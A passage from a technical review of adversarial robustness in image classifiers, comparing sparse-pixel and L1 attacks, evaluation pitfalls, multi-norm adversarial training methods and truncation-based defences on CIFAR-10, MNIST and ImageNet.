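| XCiT-S12, L-infinity | 23.4 | 28.3 | 9.7 and 14.2 | 16.3 | 8.5 |
| sAT | 75.7 | 78.4 | 75.4 and 75.0 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| sTRADES | 85.1 | 85.8 | 84.0 and 80.5 | 61.4 | 58.0 |

The L-infinity-trained networks still classify 21 to 28% of all images correctly under PGD0, but only 3 to 9% under GRS. A researcher who used PGD0 alone would therefore conclude that these networks are several times as robust as they are.

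PGD0 is even more misleading on networks trained with it. Zhong and Liu's two PGD0-trained networks keep 56.0% and 61.1% accuracy under PGD0, but only 2.4% and 4.5% under sAA. They also look more robust under PGD0 than two L1-trained networks, which keep 39.8% and 37.1%, but the L1-trained networks are more accurate under sAA.

Sigma-zero's results were weak for a different reason. It was built to minimise the number of changes, not to succeed within a fixed budget. The evaluation ran it without a pixel limit and counted an image as broken only if the result differed from the original in at most 20 pixels. If Sigma-zero returned a 25-pixel solution, it would fail this test even if a 20-pixel solution existed.

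Sigma-zero also measures a perturbation by the number of coordinates changed, whereas the budget limits the number of pixels. Changing all three channels of 20 pixels alters 60 coordinates, while changing one channel of 30 pixels alters only 30. Sigma-zero would select the second perturbation, which exceeds the 20-pixel budget. Its results of 19 to 28% on the L-infinity-trained networks therefore partly reflect this mismatch between the attack and the test. Sigma-zero does much better with 50 pixels on ImageNet, where it leaves Wong's network with 6.9% accuracy, about the same as the 6.7% under GRS.

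sPGD fails on sAT and sTRADES because it takes every gradient step, even when the step makes the loss worse for the attacker. This does limited harm to the attack where the gradient is somewhat informative, but these two networks keep 75 to 84% accuracy under sPGD. They keep only 35 to 61% under Sparse-RS, which accepts a swap only if it improves the loss for the attacker. Both networks were trained against sPGD, so they may have become better at defeating that attack than at resisting sparse perturbations in general.

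Patch attacks show that the gradient still helps an attacker on sTRADES. In Zhong and Liu's tests, the better version of sPGD left 81.7% accuracy when it could change any 20 pixels, but 46.9% when it had to place two patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Sparse-RS left 61.8% and 65.5%, so sPGD went from much weaker than Sparse-RS to much stronger on the same network. This suggests that much of sPGD's difficulty lies in choosing scattered pixels.

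### Why should the loss decide which changes to keep?

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested a version of GRS that keeps every swap instead of only those that improve the true loss. Accuracy under the attack rose from 4.6% to 26.1% on Gowal's network and from 58.0% to 87.2% on sTRADES, making the altered attack about as weak as PGD0. On the five ImageNet networks, with 50 pixels, the same change raised accuracy by 9.1 to 24.0 points.

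A simple model shows why it matters that an attack keeps only improvements. Suppose that 50 of 1,024 pixels help the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and needs at least ten of them to be helpful. The gradient doesn't indicate which pixels are helpful. An attack that moves to a new set of pixels at every step, whatever the loss, would succeed at most about once in 70 million steps. An attack that swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only the swaps that help would need about 300 steps, because it never loses the helpful pixels it has found.

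Sparse-RS has this advantage but chooses its pixels at random, which works less well on larger images. When attacks can change 50 pixels, the ImageNet XCiT keeps 40.3% accuracy against Sparse-RS and 30.5% against the better version of sPGD. Zhong and Liu also found that Sparse-RS's results had not converged after 10,000 steps, so it would break some of the remaining images if it ran longer.

On small images, using the gradient to choose pixels strengthens the attack only slightly. In a close variant of GRS, choosing pixels at random instead raised the accuracy of Gowal's network under attack from 4.3% to 4.8%. Using random colours instead of those indicated by the gradient's sign raised it to 5.4%.

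Another attack, GreedyPixel, ranks the pixels once by their gradient at the clean image, then changes only the top 20, one at a time. It left the five L-infinity-trained networks with 48 to 61% accuracy. Changing the pixels with the largest clean-image gradients is therefore a poor way to fool these networks, which counts against the idea that sparse attacks succeed mainly by changing such pixels. However, GreedyPixel may also have chosen poor colours.

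GRS also misses some adversarial examples, since sAA is a stronger attack than GRS on Sehwag's L2-trained network. GRS does better than Sparse-RS on sTRADES, but none of the measurements of single-pixel changes explain why the gradient would help there.

### L1 attacks and the pixel range

L1 attacks can also fail because they don't use their full budget. A valid perturbation must stay within the L1 budget and keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein showed that earlier attacks, including SLIDE, enforced these limits one after the other. These attacks first projected the perturbation into the L1 ball and then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. Clipping shrinks the perturbation, which can leave part of the budget unused.

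Suppose an image has two coordinates with values 0.9 and 0.1, and the L1 budget is 1. After a gradient step, the attack has raised both by 0.8, for a total change of 1.6.

| Method | Change to first coordinate | Change to second coordinate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project into the L1 ball | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Then cut off values above 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Project onto both limits at once | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

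No method can raise the first coordinate by more than 0.1. Projecting onto both limits at once accounts for this, so it does not have to cut the change to the second coordinate. Croce and Hein prove that the two-stage method never gives a larger total change than the exact projection and, under fairly weak conditions, gives a smaller one. Both take essentially the same time to compute.

The pixel range also changes which step is best. If pixel values were unbounded, the steepest L1 step would put the whole budget on one coordinate. But when values must stay between 0 and 1, no coordinate can change by more than 1. With a budget of 12, the best step therefore moves the coordinate with the largest gradient as far as it can go, then the next largest, and so on until the budget is used up. For a random image, this takes more than 24 coordinates on average. SLIDE already changes many coordinates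 per step and skips those that cannot move further, but it fixes the share of coordinates to change in advance.

Croce and Hein's attack, L1-APGD, uses the exact projection and adjusts the step size and the number of coordinates it changes. It also starts with three times the budget and reduces it in stages, which helps it find a good region to search. Croce and Hein then combined L1-APGD with two other attacks, including the black-box Square Attack, to form L1-AutoAttack. The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of four L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with an L1 budget of 12.

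| Network | SLIDE, one run | L1-APGD, one run | SLIDE, ten restarts | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | 14.2 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| Carmon | 19.7 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.3 |
| Xu and Yang | 18.2 | 10.9 | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| Kim | 25.1 | 18.9 | 19.9 | 15.1 |

A single run of L1-APGD is stronger than ten restarts of SLIDE on all four networks. Giving SLIDE the exact projection, which accounts for the pixel range, improved it only slightly, so most of the difference must come from L1-APGD's other changes.

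Some published L1 accuracies were off by much more. Xu and Yang reported 59.63%, but L1-AutoAttack reduced this to 7.6%. Kim and colleagues reported 81.18%, but a network that Croce and Hein retrained with the same code was 15.1% accurate under attack. Weak attacks can cause errors this large, but the comparison does not isolate the cause.

These results also affect how we read Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 comparison, which relied mainly on SLIDE and EAD, another gradient-based attack, with an L1 budget of 7.8. With a similar budget of 8, Croce and Hein found that L1-AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of the four L-infinity-trained networks by 6.5 to 7.7 points more than the better of SLIDE and EAD does. On four networks whose training included L1 attacks, the difference is only 1.0 to 2.6 points. The true accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity-trained network under L1 attacks may therefore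 be lower than the 16.4% they measured, which would make the asymmetry they found larger.

Training with a weak L1 attack can also produce a network that only looks robust. Croce and Hein report that L1 training with ordinary multi-step PGD sometimes seemed to work but left the network vulnerable to other attacks. They suspect that PGD's perturbations all changed about the same number of coordinates, so training never covered the rest of the L1 ball.

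### Which checks would catch these failures?

A sound evaluation compares gradient-based and gradient-free attacks on the same images, because each can fail where the other works. If a gradient-free attack is much stronger, as on the L-infinity-trained MNIST network, gradient masking is a likely cause and more gradient steps are unlikely to help. The gradient-free attack must also be strong. With an L1 budget of 12, the Pointwise Attack left Engstrom's L-infinity-trained network with 57.6% accuracy and Square Attack left it with 28.0%, but its true accuracy under attack is at most 4.9%.

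For pixel budgets, at least one attack should use the true loss to decide which changes to keep, because poor first-order predictions make sPGD fail on sAT and sTRADES. An image should count as broken if any attack succeeds on it, since the attacks miss different images. In a test of sTRADES on 2,000 images, GRS broke 100 that sAA missed, and sAA broke 33 that GRS missed.

Evaluators should also include at least one strong attack that was not used in training. PGD0 overstated the accuracy of networks trained with it by more than 50 percentage points, while a network trained with L1-APGD kept 60.3% accuracy under L1-AutoAttack and 59.7% under five outside attacks combined. An evaluator can distinguish these cases only by running outside attacks.

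The attack and the test must use the same budget and count changes in the same way. An attack that minimises the number of changed coordinates, such as sigma-zero, must be adapted before its failures are strong evidence about robustness under a 20-pixel limit. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran the network again on every reported success to confirm that the label was wrong, no more than the allowed number of pixels differed and all values were in range. This check catches invalid successes but doesn't find adversarial examples that the attack missed. For L1 attacks, the projection must also satisfy the budget and the pixel range together.

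Because sparse searches can be slow, evaluators should measure accuracy at several step counts and from several random starts. Running the close variant of GRS for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 lowered accuracy on sTRADES from 58.0% to 55.3%, and two runs of 10,000 steps lowered it to 55.8%. As long as extra search causes more misclassifications, the measured accuracy is still too high.

An evaluator can also check whether the results are consistent by restricting the attacker, for instance to patches. On ImageNet-100, patch attacks on sAT showed that its measured robustness was off by at least 51 points, and this did not require a stronger attack on scattered pixels.

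## How much robustness to both has training achieved?

Networks trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together keep roughly 40 to 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may use whichever of the three works on each image, a measure called union accuracy. The usual budgets are 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Most attacks that can change 20 pixels by any amount exceed all three budgets, and training on an L1 ball only partly protects against them.

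### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of extending adversarial training to several attacks. Both run every attack on each training image, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The "max" strategy trains only on the perturbed image with the highest loss, which prepares the network for an attacker who can choose among the attacks. The "avg" strategy trains on all the perturbed images, which lowers the average error over the attacks.

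The CIFAR-10 experiments used an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 2000/255 (about 7.8). The figures are percentages of 1,000 test images.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |
| Avg | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |

Separate networks, each trained on one attack, keep 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity and 66.2% under L1. A single network that matched both would have a union accuracy of at most 66.2%, and would reach it only if every image it classified correctly under the L1 attacks was also classified correctly under the L-infinity attack. Better training could raise either single-attack accuracy, so this limit is not fixed.

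The max network is 5.1 points below the ceiling. Its lower L1 accuracy accounts for 3.7 of those points, and the other 1.4 come from images it classifies correctly under the L1 attacks but not under the L-infinity attack. Clean accuracy barely drops. The difference between max and avg is too small to rank them on 1,000 images.

At these budgets, the trade-off is real but mild. In the model behind Theorem 1, the accuracies under the two attacks cannot sum to more than 100%, and here they sum to 128%. But 4/255 is half the usual L-infinity budget, and an attacker with this smaller budget may weaken the faint evidence in an image without reversing it, so the mild trade-off here is poor evidence about the trade-off at 8/255.

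Part of the gap may also come from too little data. Both networks reach 100% accuracy on the training set, and Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorise images because they fail to learn features that withstand both attacks.

On MNIST the same strategies did much worse. With budgets of 0.3 for L-infinity, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2, max reached a union accuracy of 52.4% and avg 49.9%, against a ceiling of 71.8%. These networks learned the threshold filters that mask gradients, so the training attacks missed many perturbations they should have found. The 19-point gap between max and the ceiling therefore reflects both the attacks' failure and any real conflict between the norms.

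### Choosing the norm at every step

The three attacks in max training run separately, and each searches only its own ball. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged them into one attack called multi steepest descent (MSD):

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
2. Take three trial steps. The L-infinity step moves every coordinate by the same amount, the L2 step follows the gradient, and the L1 step changes only the coordinates with the largest gradients.
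3. Project each result back into the ball of its own norm.
4. Keep whichever of the three has the highest loss, and return to the first step.

The attack can start with dense steps and switch to sparse ones if those become more harmful. All three trial steps use the same gradient, so training takes about twice as long as with one norm, while max and avg take nearly three times as long.

Maini and colleagues report a union accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6% for the simpler strategies, at budgets of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. On MNIST they report 58.4%, and at most 42.1% for earlier methods. Tramèr and Boneh had measured 52.4% for max training at the same three MNIST budgets, ten points more than Maini and colleagues found for any earlier method. Comparing methods across papers is unsafe when results differ this much between two sets of experiments.

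### Fine-tuning an existing robust network

Croce and Hein made a more controlled comparison in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned the same L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 for three epochs (passes through the training data) with each of five methods.

Their own method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), alternates adaptively between L1 and L-infinity attacks. It never uses L2 attacks, because the convex-hull argument for linear classifiers suggests that training against the other two also protects against L2. A method from Madaan and colleagues picks one of the three norms at random for each batch.

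The accuracies below are percentages, averaged over five runs for the fine-tuned networks.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | – |
| Random norm | 83.5 | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 | 161 |
| Avg | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 479 |
| Max | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 466 |
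| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 160 |

Eight minutes of E-AT raise the network's union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2%, but lower its L-infinity accuracy by 3.8 points and its clean accuracy by one point. An L-infinity-trained network's weakness to L1 attacks can therefore be repaired quickly, at least partly.

In this comparison, MSD beats max by only 0.4 points, less than the variation between runs, whereas Maini and colleagues found that it beat the simpler strategies by 6.4 points. Three epochs of training from a shared starting point may be too few for the methods to diverge, but Croce and Hein write that the results are not far from those of full training.

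E-AT does not train on L2 attacks, but its L2 accuracy of 68.1% is as high as that of the methods that do. This is good evidence that the convex-hull argument also holds approximately for deep networks.

In these results, which use the full L-infinity budget, every fine-tuned network's union accuracy is within about three points of its L-infinity accuracy, so few images withstand the L-infinity attack but fall to another. The best union accuracy is 42.6%, which is 5.5 points below the original network's L-infinity accuracy of 48.1%. Tramèr and Boneh found about the same shortfall at the smaller budget of 4/255.

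The loss of robustness is larger for L1 attacks, but union accuracy does not show this. The fine-tuned networks keep 46 to 49% accuracy under L1 attacks, while a network that Croce and Hein had earlier trained only on L1 attacks kept 60.3% at the same budget. Because the training methods differed, the gap of more than 11 points is a rough estimate of how much the two kinds of robustness conflict.

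Croce and Hein also found that L1 training alone gives no particular robustness to L-infinity attacks. This qualifies Tramèr and Boneh's more encouraging result, in which an L1-trained network kept 53.4% accuracy under an L-infinity attack of size 4/255.

The starting network matters more than the choice among these methods. Croce and Hein applied three epochs of E-AT to a very large L-infinity-trained WideResNet-70-16 from Gowal and colleagues, which raised its union accuracy above 51%, a record at the time. That is about nine points more than E-AT achieved with the ResNet-18, whereas the five methods differ by only two points. On ImageNet, a single epoch of E-AT produced the first network with robustness to all three norms.

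### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly refined these methods, and its numbers are hard to line up with the earlier ones. *RAMP* (2024), by Jiang and Singh, is a training method for robustness to several norms. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to Jiang and Singh's framework, and claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sets of budgets:

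| Set | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L-infinity budget | 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Larger L2 budget | 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 |

The L-infinity attack is redundant at the smaller L-infinity budget, because changing all 3,072 coordinates by 2/255 gives an L2 norm of 0.43, so the L2 ball already contains every L-infinity perturbation. A high union accuracy at that budget is therefore no more evidence about the conflict between sparse and dense attacks than accuracy against L1 and L2 attacks alone. The other set of budgets allows L2 changes three times the usual size, which makes it harder than Croce and Hein's test. Neither result can be compared directly with their 42% or 51%.

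The term "union robustness" can also mislead. *Generalist++* (2025) compares MSD, E-AT and RAMP with its own method, but defines union robustness as the average of L-infinity and L2 accuracy. By that definition, Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 would score 54% before any fine-tuning. Its accuracy would be at most 48.1% against an attacker who could choose between those two norms, and 7.7% against one who could also use L1.

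*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports true union accuracy over all three norms on two other datasets. CIFAR-100 has images like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The method trains a mixture of experts, a network with several specialised parts and a router that selects which of them process each image. It takes the experts from a curve that connects trained networks in the space of possible weights. The comparison also includes ERMC, another multi-norm method.

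| Dataset | MSD | ERMC | Robust CurveMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.2 | 15.9 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 35.8 | 37.5 | 39.7 |

The gains over MSD are 3.0 and 3.8 points, and clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 is 73.6%. On CIFAR-100, the network's accuracy under L1 attacks alone is 28.4%, ten points above its union accuracy, so L1 attacks are no longer its main weakness.

Tramèr and Boneh warn that combining two classifiers, each robust to one kind of perturbation, can give a classifier robust to neither. When a router chooses between the two, an attacker may be able to mislead it into choosing the wrong one, so a sound test has to attack the router and the classifiers together.

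Two further papers measured conflicts between attacks rather than proposing a network with higher union accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models and found that accuracy under the worst norm averaged 23.5 points below L-infinity accuracy. L-infinity-trained models were consistently weakest against L1 attacks. Someone who chooses a model by its L-infinity ranking can therefore badly overestimate its robustness.

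*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) began with an L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model and measured how training on each of 21 attacks affected robustness to the others. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which alter an image's appearance in other ways, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-limited ones. The effects over all pairs summed to −0.355, so the harm slightly outweighed the benefit overall.

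### Does robustness to an L1 ball carry over to a few pixels?

An L1 budget of 12 is enough to change only four colour pixels from black to white, so it is too small to let an attacker change 20 pixels freely. Spread over 20 pixels, it allows an average change of only 0.2 per coordinate. Even if all 20 pixels were mid-grey, which leaves the least room for change, changing them fully would take a budget of 30.

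An L1 budget of 60 would cover every 20-pixel attack and would also let the attacker move all 3,072 coordinates by almost 5/255. A network that resisted every attack within that budget would therefore also resist Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity attack, but nothing in the experiments so far suggests that training can get close to that level of robustness.

L1 training still helps against attacks outside its own budget, as Zhong and Liu showed with 20 changed pixels. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern with a budget on the number of changed coordinates in *σ-zero*, which introduced the sigma-zero attack. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 under the strongest single attack in each test.

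| Network | Trained against | 24 coordinates | 50 coordinates | 100 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | L-infinity | 22.9 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| Augustin | L2 | 24.9 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Croce and Hein | L1 | 61.3 | 27.0 | 1.5 |
| Jiang | L1 | 44.1 | 15.4 | 0.4 |

When an attacker can change 24 coordinates, the L1-trained networks keep two to three times as much accuracy as the others. Those changes can have an L1 norm of up to 24, twice the training budget, so some of this protection extends beyond the L1 ball used in training. The protection shrinks as the attacker changes more coordinates and is almost gone at 100.

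These budgets do not convert exactly to pixels, because 50 coordinates can come from as few as 17 pixels or as many as 50. Cinà and colleagues also gave most attacks only 1,000 steps, so longer searches might lower the figures.

L1 training also differs from sparse training in the images it uses. An L1 attack can spread its budget over many pixels, and Shirian and colleagues showed that on standard networks this often weakens the attack only slightly. An L1-trained network must therefore learn to resist many moderate changes as well as a few large ones. This may be part of the reason sAT and sTRADES, which train on changes to a limited number of pixels, do so much better against sparse attacks.

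Training on several norms is unlikely to give more robustness to 20-pixel attacks than L1 training does. Zhong and Liu's main comparison contains no multi-norm network, but E-AT's network uses the same L1 budget as the L1-trained one and has a lower L1 accuracy. We expect its accuracy with 20 changed pixels to be between the 5 to 7% of the L-infinity-trained networks and the 17% of the L1-trained ones. A union accuracy of 42% or 51% therefore does not imply robustness to 20-pixel attacks.

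### Can a network ignore the altered pixels?

A different kind of defence changes how the network adds up its inputs. Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, applied truncation, which Delgosha and colleagues had studied in linear classifiers, to neural networks. With the products of inputs and weights sorted from the largest, s₁, to the smallest, a truncated unit in the first layer computes

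$$\langle w,x\rangle_k=\sum_{i=k+1}^{d-k}s_i$$

Suppose the products are 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and −1. They add up to 8, and with k = 1 the truncated sum is 6. If an attacker changes the first product from 3 to −100, the ordinary sum drops to −95. The truncated unit discards the −100 and one of the 2s, leaving a sum of 3, which still has the right sign.

The theory concerns two classes whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with opposite means. Let νᵢ be the mean of coordinate i divided by its standard deviation, which measures how informative that coordinate is. Beliaev and colleagues scale the problem so that the best classifier makes 15.9% errors without an attack. They start from a limit on every possible defence. For any group A of coordinates, an attacker with a budget of

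$$k=\log d\,\sum_{i\in A}|\nu_i|$$

can make the group almost useless. The attacker replaces some of its values with random ones, just often enough that the group looks the same under both labels. The classifier must then rely on the remaining coordinates.

Their main theorem is that a truncated linear classifier with the best possible weights comes close to this limit. If the best classifier of any kind can tolerate a budget that grows like some power of d, the truncated one can tolerate a budget that grows like nearly the same power, with nearly the same error. It is essential that the weights be chosen for the attack, and in a neural network, adversarial training chooses them.

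The guarantee does not reach networks of realistic size. The theorem applies only to errors above

$$0.159+\frac{1}{\log d}+\sqrt{\frac{2}{\log d}}$$

and below 0.5, the error from guessing. With natural logarithms, no such error exists until d is about seven billion. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the theorem is a reason to try truncation and not a guarantee that it works on images.

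Beliaev and colleagues set k to 10 and truncated the first layer of a small fully connected network for MNIST. For CIFAR, they applied truncation before the first layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network, and they describe this extension as heuristic. They trained all the networks on adversarial examples from Sparse-RS, with up to 10 changed pixels and 300 queries per image. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the attacks in the table used 5,000 queries per image.

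| Network | Clean | 3 pixels | 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7 | 93.0 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR, ordinary | 87.7 | 39.7 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR, truncated | 87.3 | 67.8 | 53.1 |

Truncation greatly improves robustness in both cases. It barely reduces clean accuracy and adds only a little computation to each first-layer unit. But the true robust accuracies are probably well below those in the table. On the truncated CIFAR network with 8 changed pixels, accuracy fell from 70.7% with 300 queries to 61.3% with 1,000 and 53.1% with 5,000, and showed no sign of levelling off.

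The size of the benefit also depends on how much a pixel's value may change. Beliaev and colleagues wanted to defend against unlimited changes, so they let their attacks set pixels to values up to 100 times the normal range. An ordinary network is unlikely to withstand such values. They measured the effect of the allowed range with the Pointwise Attack, and the table gives the median number of pixels it had to change.

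| Network | Up to 100 times the normal range | Normal range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1 | 13 |
| MNIST, truncated | 17 | 21 |
| CIFAR, ordinary | 2 | 3 |
| CIFAR, truncated | 11 | 17 |

Within the normal range, truncation raises the median on MNIST from 13 pixels to 21, which is useful but far smaller than the rise from 1 to 17. On CIFAR the gain remains large, but the Pointwise Attack is weak on CIFAR-10, so a stronger attack would probably need fewer pixels.

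Sparse-RS attacked the truncated networks directly, both in training and in testing, so it could keep any change that got past the truncation. But it is a general-purpose random search, whereas an attack built for this defence would use values large enough to shift the sum but not so large that a unit discards them. It could also exploit the differences between units, which have their own weights and therefore discard different inputs. Gradients alone would be a poor guide, because the gradient through a discarded product is zero.

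The main experiments include no dense attack, and there is little reason to expect truncation to stop one. On MNIST, each truncated unit discards 20 of its 784 products, and an L-infinity attacker can still shift the other 764. Truncation may also make dense attacks easier. In the model behind Theorem 1, only the one strong feature remains useful under an L-infinity attack, and giving it a large weight would produce the kind of outlying product that truncation discards.
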